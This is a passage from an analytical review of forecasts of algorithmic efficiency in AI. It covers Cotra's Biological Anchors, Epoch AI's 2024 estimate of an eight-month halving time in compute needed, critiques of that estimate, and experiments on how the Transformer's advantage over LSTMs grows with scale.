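Cotra's efficiency forecast was too low mainly because the 16-month trend she started from was too slow, and partly because she slowed it further. Counting halvings per year separates the two errors, because halvings add while annual factors multiply. Her forecast halving time of 2.5 years is 0.4 halvings a year, the 16-month trend is 0.75, and a threefold annual gain is about 1.58. The forecast was therefore too low by 1.18 halvings a year. Her adjustment accounts for 0.35 of these, or about 30 percent, and the starting trend accounts for the other 70 percent.

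Over five years, Cotra's forecast implies a 4-fold saving in compute and the later estimate a 243-fold one, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 61. A factor of 3.4 came from her assumption that progress would be slower than the measured trend, and the remaining factor of 18 came from the trend itself. The compute needed had been halving every 16 months, which is an annual gain of 1.7-fold, far below the 3-fold of the later estimate.

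This split is uncertain because Ho and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the true figure is 14.3 months, the 16-month trend was nearly right and Cotra's adjustment caused about 80 percent of the error. If it is 4.5 months, the adjustment caused about 15 percent. The forecast is too slow in either case. Since the threefold figure rests mostly on data from before 2020, the comparison is better evidence of how well image classifiers serve as a guide to language models than of whether progress sped up after Cotra wrote.

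Alexander attributes the slow trend to the ease of the task, which was matching AlexNet. He writes that measured progress can vary tenfold depending on whether researchers look at an easy task, where they have already found most of the improvements, or a hard one. Advancing the frontier of AI is hard, so progress there was faster.

The vision data support this only at very high accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, the tenfold difference appears only at an accuracy slightly above what the best models without extra training data had achieved. Hernandez and Brown found roughly the same rate for a harder target as for AlexNet's accuracy.

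In language, the limited evidence points the other way. Megatron-LM was a harder target than GPT-2 because it predicted text better, and in the side check by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed to match it fell much more slowly. Two trend lines, each fitted to only a few models, can't establish that harder targets bring slower gains, but they make it hard to attribute the gap between 16 months and 8 months to difficulty.

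A difference between fields fits the record better. If Cotra had averaged Hernandez and Brown's vision rate with the rate implied by their six-month halving time for translation, she would have gotten about 1.4 halvings a year, or an annual factor of 2.6. But the translation figure was too weak in 2020 to deserve equal weight, even if the average is easy to recommend in hindsight.

The later figure also does little to test Cotra's main reason for assuming a slower trend. She was forecasting the compute needed for a transformative model and expected efficiency gains on narrower tasks to carry over only in part. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, one of the narrower tasks she had in mind. If only part of the threefold gain applied to broader abilities, her forecast was less wrong than a comparison of 1.3 with 3 implies.

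### Criticisms made before the outcome was known

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected mainly to Cotra's reliance on Moore's law. If computing power keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford almost any route to AI, even imitating hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so the other details hardly matter. Nostalgebraist mentioned efficiency almost in passing, noting that the forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers and complaining that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Nostalgebraist was right that this input was weak, but gave no reason to think efficiency was improving faster than Cotra assumed, and advised putting less trust in all the dates.

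Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also thought her whole forecast was overconfident because she had entered the halving times for compute prices and efficiency as fixed numbers rather than as ranges of possible values that changed over time. Cotra published tools that let readers try their own values, but her headline probabilities didn't include uncertainty about the efficiency rate. The Direct Approach did treat the rate as a range, and its interval for the vision baseline included 3.

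Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, he distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a paradigm shift that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent. He also argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought, because if existing methods would not produce it until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

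Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction but, so far, wrong about the reason, since progress has mostly come from scaling up and refining existing methods. Later measurement could correct Cotra's forecast of 1.3, but Yudkowsky offered no rate, so a measured gain of 3 neither confirms nor refutes his argument.

The best-known defense came from Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for bounding plausible dates. Cotra's numbers look better when read as bounds. She gave transformative AI an 18 percent chance of arriving by 2036 in her best guess, and 45 percent under her aggressive settings. But Alexander notes that the report put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early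 as today's median expectation, which is a poor result even for a bound.

### Would one correction have rescued the forecast?

Alexander argues that replacing the efficiency rate alone would have brought Cotra's date very close to current expectations, which he describes as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Correcting the growth of physical compute as well would have made the report look prescient. He also puts the distance between the training runs of 2020 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing that distance by the yearly growth in effective compute gives a rough check of his argument:

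| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original rates | 2.4 | about 2051 |
| Efficiency at the unslowed 16-month trend | 3.1 | about 2044 |
| Efficiency corrected to 3 | 5.5 | about 2036 |
| Physical compute corrected to 3.6 | 4.8 | about 2038 |
| Both corrected | 10.8 | about 2032 |

With the original rates, the shortcut gives a date near Cotra's actual median, so it is roughly accurate. It supports Alexander's claim that correcting efficiency alone would have moved the date most of the way. However, correcting only physical compute would have moved it almost as far, so efficiency was not the forecast's only major error.

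The table also assumes that efficiency can improve without limit, whereas Cotra set a ceiling. Her ceiling for the genome and medium-horizon anchors was 1,000-fold, which lets algorithms cover only three of the twelve orders of magnitude. At her rate of growth for physical compute, the other nine take until about 2054, however quickly the efficiency gains arrive. Changing the halving time without raising the ceiling would hardly have moved a median near the middle of her range. Alexander's correction therefore needs both a faster rate of efficiency gains and a much higher ceiling. Cotra's ceilings do look too low in hindsight. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020, and that rate applied to the systems she had in mind, the gains would have passed 100-fold in 2024 and reached 1,000-fold in 2026.

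Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives another reason for caution. Alexander reports that the model yields AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox had also lowered the compute requirement. Updating the growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement alone, from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028; the 2030 figure is an average over several scenarios. Crox got the lower requirement by estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks and working forward from there, but he conceded that this share was hard to establish from evidence. More than half of the revision therefore came from a judgment about how hard AGI is, which could not have been derived from measurements of efficiency.

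Crox kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of research yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so to fit a threefold gain he also had to assume that the inputs to AI research were growing 2.4-fold a year. Davidson had derived the 1.25 figure from Cotra's slow rate. If the historical rate was faster, the returns to research may have been higher too, and extra research would then raise efficiency more than it does in either version of the model.

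Some critics doubted that a better efficiency figure would have changed the conclusion. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the date in advance, and that with a faster efficiency rate, some other input would have shifted to keep the result respectable. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

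Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to choose a different rate, because only one suitable study existed, and that even rounding its figure up would have left the date far too late. The table supports the second point, since the unslowed trend gives 2044. The first point is weaker, because that study reported halving times of 16 months for vision and six for translation, and Christiano's reading of Grace extended to 36. By the same rough arithmetic, halving times from six to 36 months give dates from about 2034 to 2053. An honest forecaster could therefore have reached either date from the evidence Cotra cited, though this doesn't show that pressure influenced the choice.

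Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing the inputs he disagreed with, and getting a median of around 2030. He counts this in the framework's favor and considers his later forecasts a continuation of it. Critics answered in 2026 that if a method can produce 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills in the numbers, the result comes from the forecaster's intuition. Another objection was that multiplying rough guesses gives a usable answer only when each guess is off by a small factor. That can't be assumed for a comparison with the computation done by the brains of every animal that ever lived, most of which took place in nematode worms.

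These objections apply much more to the compute requirement than to efficiency. Forecasters had no track record to check the requirement against, and they have since looked for other ways to set it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* kept the idea of effective compute but replaced the biological comparisons with an extrapolation of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Researchers can measure an efficiency rate, but in 2020 nobody had yet done so systematically for language models.

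## The 2024 statistical estimate from 231 language models

Epoch AI filled this gap in March 2024, when Ho and colleagues posted the first version of their study of language models. They collected published test results rather than training models themselves, and fitted a scaling law in which a year of progress has the same effect as a larger model and more training text. They estimated a halving time of about eight months, which later writers used to grade the forecasts of 2020 and 2023.

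### The data

The study covers 2012 to 2023 and uses three standard tests of text prediction: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The two WikiText tests use the same test articles from Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues found about 400 models in some 200 papers and ran the tests on 25 models themselves. They needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size, and about 231 models had all four. Slightly under half were Transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

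They used at most three models from any one paper in the main analysis, so that a few papers with many results would not dominate. They also left out models made by distillation, compression or automated design search, and models that retrieve text from an external database, because they expected these to scale differently.

Most of the models were small. Among those with known training compute, about 80 percent used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 10^23. The data are also sparse before 2017.

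### From the scaling law to a halving time

Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replace the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D, with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If g_D is 0.9, for example, a dataset is worth e^0.9, or about 2.5 times, as much as a dataset of the same size a year earlier. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the formula they fitted:

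L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−p × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q × t)

The other symbols mean the same as in the original law. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the last two terms shrink as N and D grow. The new coefficients p and q determine how quickly those terms shrink each year when N and D stay the same. The main version sets E, the loss that no model can remove, to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

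The efficiency growth rates follow from the fitted coefficients: g_N is p/α and g_D is q/β. Dividing by the exponent converts a fall in loss into the amount of extra scale that would have produced the same fall. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. The halving time in months is therefore

H = 12 × ln 2 / (p/α + q/β)

In the first version of the paper, Ho and colleagues report α = 0.068, p = 0.004, β = 0.040 and q = 0.036. With these values, parameter efficiency grows at 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06 a year, and data efficiency at 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year. The sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months and an annual factor of 2.6. The published halving time is slightly different, at 8.4 months, because they refitted the formula to 100 resampled versions of the dataset and reported the median.

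In this example, almost all of the progress comes from better use of data, but the evidence does not firmly support that split. Neither p nor q is statistically significantly different from zero. In the resampled fits, p tends to be low when q is high, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's guide that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameter efficiency.

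The formula also measures compute only loosely, because D is the size of the dataset, while training compute depends on how much text a model processes. Some models in the sample made hundreds of passes over a small dataset. When Ho and colleagues counted all the text processed, their central estimate of the halving time fell to 3.5 months, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months. When they also assumed a single pass for models whose number of passes was not reported, the estimate rose to 9.1 months. They preferred dataset size because it is simpler and because repeated passes bring diminishing returns.

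### Choosing among 90 models

Ho and colleagues compared 15 formulas of this kind, each with six strengths of regularization, a penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero. The formulas differed in whether progress affected parameters, data or both, and in which coefficients could vary between tests. In some, the exponents could change over time or differ for Transformers.

They ranked these 90 combinations by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fitting. The formula they chose has separate values of A and B for each test but a single rate of progress for all three. Its average squared error was 0.0486. A formula with a separate rate for each test did about as well, at 0.0485, but they preferred the simpler one because it gave a single answer.

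The ranking is good evidence that models improved for reasons other than size. Formulas that assumed no yearly progress had errors of at least 0.063, about 30 percent higher than the chosen formula's. The ranking is much weaker evidence of how fast models improved, because formulas that predicted almost equally well gave quite different halving times. Across the ten best combinations, the 95 percent interval for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

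Ho and colleagues rejected a formula that used only total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. It implied halving times of one to five months, and it treated a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 pieces of text as equal to a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 pieces. Its prediction error was also very high in the paper's first version, at 0.72. In the version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, the error is only 0.055, lower than that of the formulas that assume no algorithmic progress. The main remaining reason to reject the formula is therefore its implausible treatment of tiny models.

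### Compute, algorithms and two innovations

Ho and colleagues compared the contributions of algorithms and compute in two ways. They first extrapolated the halving time over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, which gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for nearly 60 percent of that growth.

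The figure of 22,000 corresponds to a halving time of about 7.5 months and is very sensitive to it. With the 8.4 months from the first version's preferred formula, the gain would be about 7,400-fold, and with the 6.1 months from the published version's, about 210,000-fold. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, so the 22,000-fold total is an extrapolation. They would not expect to find such a gain, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to allow the comparison.

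The paper's other method uses Shapley values, a game-theory technique for dividing credit. It starts with an older model and swaps in the newer model's size, data and date one at a time, measuring how much each change lowers the predicted perplexity. It then averages the results over every possible order, because the effect of a change depends on which others came before it. In the published version, better algorithms account for 44 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7 percent of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. The paper summarizes the range as 5 to 40 percent, with larger models and datasets accounting for the rest.

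Developers increased compute so quickly after 2018 that the same rate of algorithmic progress made up a smaller share of the total improvement. This falling share is compatible with the eight-month estimate because Shapley values divide up a fall in perplexity, while the halving time measures savings in compute.

To estimate what the Transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues added a term that multiplies the Transformer's predicted loss by a constant below one. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer lowered loss by 4.6 percent, a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, meaning that an older design would have needed about seven times as much compute to reach the same loss. The published version puts the reduction at 5.4 percent and the gain at 9.6, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The fitted exponents are so small that even a large increase in scale barely lowers the loss, which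 makes a reduction of about 5 percent equivalent to a large increase in compute. If the true exponents are larger, the Transformer's gain is smaller.

Ho and colleagues compare this gain to almost two years of ordinary progress. Removing a 9.6-fold gain from the 22,000-fold total leaves about 2,300-fold, or a halving time of nearly 10 months, so in this model the fast rate doesn't depend on the Transformer alone. They also tried to check this by fitting the model only to non-Transformer designs. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval was wide enough to include no progress.

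The other innovation Ho and colleagues studied was Chinchilla scaling, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. Developers had been following a 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which favored very large models trained on relatively little data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that smaller models trained on more data would use the same compute more effectively. Ho and colleagues first estimated the compute saving at 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and fourfold for one the size of PaLM, Google's large model of 2022. Epoch AI's summary of the study equated this to 8 to 16 months of progress. The published version lowers the savings to between 1.25- and 1.6-fold, or two to five months of progress at a halving time of 7.5 months.

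The fitted rate does not include most of this saving. N and D enter the formula separately, so a better balance between them changes the inputs but not the yearly coefficients p and q. A forecast of total compute savings based on the halving time would therefore omit such improvements.

### How the interval changed

The headline estimate stayed at about eight months between the two versions, but its interval widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. Ho and colleagues attribute the change to correcting errors found in a second check of the data and to combining formulas differently. The first version pooled the ten best combinations of formula and regularization, several of which could share a formula. The published paper pools the best version of each formula, which better represents the disagreement between formulas.

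The headline intervals are also not directly comparable. The earlier one is a 95 percent interval for the preferred formula alone, while the later one is a 90 percent interval for the pooled estimate. The 95 percent intervals for each kind of estimate are:

| Version | Estimate | Median halving time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Same interval as annual factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, March 2024 | Preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
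| First version, March 2024 | Pooled formulas | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 1.6 to 256 |
| NeurIPS, 2024 | Preferred formula | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 1.8 to 32 |
| NeurIPS, 2024 | Pooled formulas | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 1.4 to about 10,000 |
| Epoch AI guide, 2026 | Updated data | about 7.6 | 2 to 20.5 | 1.5 to 64 |

The preferred formula's median fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, mainly because the estimate of the exponent β fell from 0.040 to 0.030, a change of about one standard error. The estimate of q hardly changed. The growth rate of data efficiency is q/β, so the lower β raised that rate from about 0.9 to nearly 1.3 a year.

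The last row comes from Epoch AI's guide, in which Ho gives the study's result as a threefold annual gain. The interval in this row is wider than the first version's but narrower than the published pooled one. Ho attributes the widening to updated data and writes that an error Parker Whitfill found in the study's code made little difference.

The slow end of the interval stays between 1.4 and 1.8 times a year in every row, while the fast end ranges from about 6 to 10,000. Cotra's 1.3 falls outside every interval, though only narrowly outside the widest. If the formula is sound, the data are therefore stronger evidence against a very slow rate than against a very fast one. Ho and colleagues are nonetheless skeptical of the very fast rates.

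### Compute and date rise together

The tendency of newer models to be larger as well, which statisticians call collinearity, is among the limitations that Ho and colleagues list.

A simplified case shows how much it can matter. Suppose that data is the only constraint, that training datasets grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every year, and that loss falls by about 7.6 percent a year. The fitted formula then requires β + q to equal 0.076, but any pair of values with that sum fits equally well:

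| β (benefit of more data) | q (yearly progress) | Efficiency growth, q/β | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.90 | 9 months |
| 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.27 | 31 months |

The top row uses the study's own coefficients, and the bottom row gives almost exactly the rate Cotra assumed. Both values of β are inside the first version's 95 percent interval of 0.023 to 0.062.

The real data are less ambiguous because researchers kept publishing small models after 2018, and these can be compared with equally small earlier ones. But the estimate depends heavily on models with unusual amounts of data or compute for their time, which were rare.

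As a side check that requires no exponents, Ho and colleagues compare models with about the same perplexity. In the published version, the halving time is 11.7 months at Megatron-LM's level of performance and 16.6 months at that of ALiBi, a later Transformer, which correspond to annual factors of 2.0 and 1.65. Each rate is based on only a few models, but both are slower than the fitted rate.

### Differences between laboratories

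A further problem would remain even if scale and date were unrelated. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what happens when they do not. He simplified the formula to the part that depends on data and added a term, ε, for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year:

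ln L = ln B − β × ln D − q × t − β × ε

Researchers can observe D and t but not ε, which is probably related to D because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If ε were unrelated to D, it would only add noise.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models have low loss for both reasons, but a researcher who can't see the methods will attribute the whole effect to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, q/β, is too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they can compete without more, the study overstates progress. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the error in the estimated rate always has the opposite sign to the correlation between ln D and ε. He finds both positive and negative correlations plausible. Large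 firms tend to have strong engineering teams as well as large datasets, but a firm that is already winning with modest data has little reason to collect more.

To see how large the error might be, Whitfill ran simulations with the study's actual dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

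He bases his argument that the true rate is much slower on a comparison of estimates of the exponent β. Hoffmann and colleagues, and later researchers who reanalyzed their results, estimated β at about 0.37 from experiments that held the algorithm fixed, so differences between developers could not affect it. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is q/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes it about nine times slower. The study's halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years, or an annual factor of about 1.1. Cotra's forecast would then have been too fast rather than too slow.

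Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons to doubt a correction that large. The argument changes β but keeps q at its old value, although both come from the same fit. Setting E to zero probably lowers both. Suppose E, the loss that no model can remove, is 1.7, and a larger dataset lowers total loss from 3.0 to 2.5. Total loss falls by 17 percent, but the removable part falls by 38 percent, from 1.3 to 0.8. A formula without E has to fit the smaller percentage, so it gives a smaller β and, for the same reason, a smaller q. The ratio q/β may then change very little.

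Ho and colleagues doubted that omitting E explained their low exponents, because adding it barely changed them. But the fit that included E estimated it at about zero, so this was a weak test. They thought the range of model sizes was more important. Over most of that range, the scaling laws of Hoffmann and of Kaplan have similar slopes despite very different exponents, so they are hard to distinguish using the data.

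The direct comparisons in the same paper also count against a ninefold correction. They do not use β, and they give halving times of 12 to 17 months rather than six years. Differences between developers could distort them too, since the later models might come from better teams, but for the ninefold correction to be right, those differences would have to explain most of the measured saving.

In his reply in Epoch AI's guide, Ho calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but he still believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because other studies with different methods reached similar rates. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

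Agreement between studies is less reassuring than it seems because, as Whitfill points out, the same bias can affect almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to train. Most of the studies Ho cites rely on such models. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Alternatively, researchers could look for events that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods. Ho also mentions a recent small model that used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Comparisons at equal compute answer Whitfill better than agreement between studies does, since they don't require an estimate of the benefit of scale.

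### Published models and changing tests

The study includes only models that researchers chose to train and describe. They rarely publish failures, and they almost never train an outdated design at a modern scale, which is the comparison the halving time is meant to represent. When a paper described ten or more models, Ho and colleagues favored those with the lowest perplexity. If researchers got better over time at tuning models for these tests before publishing, the study's estimate of algorithmic progress would include that improvement.

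Changes in testing could have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues argue that the fitted rate, a fall in perplexity of about 10 percent a year, is too large to come from yearly changes in how researchers run the tests. But some one-time changes had much larger effects. Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words lowered one model's perplexity by about 30 percent, as much as three years of measured progress. In another experiment, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed amount of training data cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Researchers adopted such changes at different times, so they add noise as well as bias. A version of the formula that adjusts for vocabulary size gave almost the same halving time as the main one.

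In a check for the published version, Ho and colleagues found that about 13 percent of their models had been trained on the test text as well as the training text. When they restricted the analysis to models trained only on the training text, the halving time was 5.7 months, so this contamination does not seem to explain the fast rate.

The 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a different objection, arguing that the eight-month figure is mostly a product of how the study measures progress. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and never improved their algorithms again, its advantage over LSTMs could still have grown tenfold by 2025 because they trained larger models. The study's method would count this as a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 39 percent a year, although nobody had discovered anything new. The post relies on experiments by Gundlach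 and colleagues, which suggest that much of the Transformer's gain did depend on scale.

Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility by testing a formula with separate exponents for Transformers. In the first version of the paper, it predicted slightly worse than their preferred formula, and they concluded that changes in the exponents had been unimportant. After they corrected the data, it predicted better, with an error of 0.0438 against 0.0468, but the published text still describes the preferred formula as the better one. The difference is small, but the corrected data give less reason to assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

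If savings do depend on scale, no single number describes how much algorithms have improved. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) discusses two possible measures. One is how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the performance of 2024, and the other is how much less the algorithms of 2024 would need to match that of 2020. If newer algorithms are more useful at larger scales, the first measure gives a larger figure. A fitted rate averages over many levels of performance and cannot show which figure applies to a particular forecast.

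### Using the fit as a forecast

Projecting the eight-month trend forward assumes a steady rate. Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The central estimate was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a big acceleration and too little data to detect a small one. The test shows no sign of a slowdown after the Transformer, but it cannot establish that progress was steady enough to extrapolate.

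Collinearity makes some forecasts riskier than others. In the simplified example above, both pairs of coefficients predict that loss will fall by about 7.6 percent a year as long as datasets keep growing by a factor of e every year. If datasets stop growing, one pair predicts a fall of 3.6 percent a year and the other 1.6 percent. A forecaster can therefore use the fit to predict the performance of future models with some confidence if developers continue to scale up as before. The fit is much less reliable for predicting what better algorithms would achieve if compute stopped growing, or how soon a small developer could match a leading model. Ho and colleagues warn that their work offers no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones.

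Biological Anchors and Davidson's model needed a separate rate for algorithms, which the fit measures least well. Over five years, the 2026 interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year implies a reduction in the compute needed of between 8-fold and a billionfold. Even the central rate of three times a year rests mostly on models smaller than GPT-3.

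## Whether the Transformer's gain could have been foreseen

A rate fitted to hundreds of models doesn't show which inventions produced it. The largest architectural change in the record is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which began in 2017. A forecaster that year could have worked out that Transformers needed far less compute than LSTMs. Predicting that this advantage would keep growing as developers trained larger models would have been much harder. Later experiments suggest that the growing advantage explains much of the efficiency trend.

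### What the first results showed

The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer listed the training compute of its translation models next to that of earlier systems. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used those figures to estimate the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 20- to 50-fold. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and did at least as well as an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and did about as well as a system that took 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much.

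Anyone could have done these divisions in 2017, but they don't measure the advantage over LSTMs. The system that took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP was an ensemble of convolutional networks. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, so it takes several times as much compute to train as one model, but it usually scores only a little higher. Part of the 52-fold ratio therefore comes from the ensemble's extra compute. Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold figure uses an LSTM system, but one from 2014. The first statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues is lower, at 7.2-fold, but its 95 percent interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

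A forecaster who accepted one of these numbers would have treated the Transformer as a one-time efficiency gain. Research from 2017 supported that view. Hestness and colleagues compared the LSTM with another recurrent network, and one training method with another, and found no difference in how quickly error fell as the amount of data grew. If two designs improve at the same rate, the ratio between the resources they need is the same at every scale, so one measurement is enough to find it.

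### Changing one component at a time

In November 2025 Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models on a standard collection of web text. They later revised the paper, changing the numbers slightly.

The first experiments started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The learning rate (the size of the training steps) was tuned for each variant. The experiments then compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

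| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each layer rescales its signals | after the main step | before the main step | 1.87 |
| Optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word positions | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in a layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Rescaling method | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
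| Learning-rate schedule | older schedules | cosine decay | under 1.05 |

No single change in the table halved the compute needed, and the changes saved less together than their separate results implied. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicted that the modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the older components. The separate results predicted a 3.55-fold gap between the Retro and modern versions, but the measured gap was 1.33-fold.

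They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern model than in its original setting because the surrounding parts no longer suit it. A forecaster who multiplies published improvements together will therefore overestimate the total gain. The published figures also tend to be high, since the papers that proposed these techniques reported significantly larger gains than later comparisons did.

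The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs and is less certain than it looks. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is not far below the predicted 3.55. For the LSTM, comparing individual runs gives 5.9, so the shortfall is large by either method.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues relied on earlier studies. They credited mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with at most a twofold gain. In all, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

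### Gains that grow with compute

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. In the paper's first version, these figures were 6.3 and 26.

This happens when the losses of two designs fall at different rates. Suppose that for each design, the loss above the irreducible minimum E follows a power law in compute C:

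Old design: L − E = K_old × C^(−a)

New design: L − E = K_new × C^(−b)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the old design needs to match the new one. Dividing that by the new design's compute gives the gain:

Gain = (K_old / K_new)^(1/a) × C_new^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, with K values of 39.7 and 86.2 and a minimum loss of 1.9. The gain then grows as compute to the power 0.39, or about sixfold for every hundredfold increase in compute:

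| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 7,900 |

Only the first row is within the range covered by training runs of both designs. Even the 29-fold figure depends on extending a curve. According to Anson Ho's guide for Epoch AI, the Transformer's 26-fold advantage in the first version appeared at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An LSTM would have needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the Transformer, but the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17.

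The Transformer's exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in other work that split text the same way. The LSTM's exponent is harder to check because few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale. In speech recognition, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) reports exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, with LSTMs ahead at small sizes. Transformers therefore scale better in speech too, but by a smaller margin. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies their relative advantage by about 1.5 in speech, compared with 2.4 in text.

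The weakness is also specific to the plain LSTM, not common to all recurrent networks. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same training compute. If researchers had found that redesign in 2017, the measured gain from switching to Transformers would have been much smaller.

Most of the later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as independent of scale. But even this small difference, if real, would more than double the modern version's advantage as compute rises from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP.

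Sanderson and colleagues had proposed a similar division earlier in 2025. They called an advance compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale, and put the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs in that group. To test the idea, they trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and measured the gain from several techniques:

| Technique | Their classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
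|---|---|---|---|
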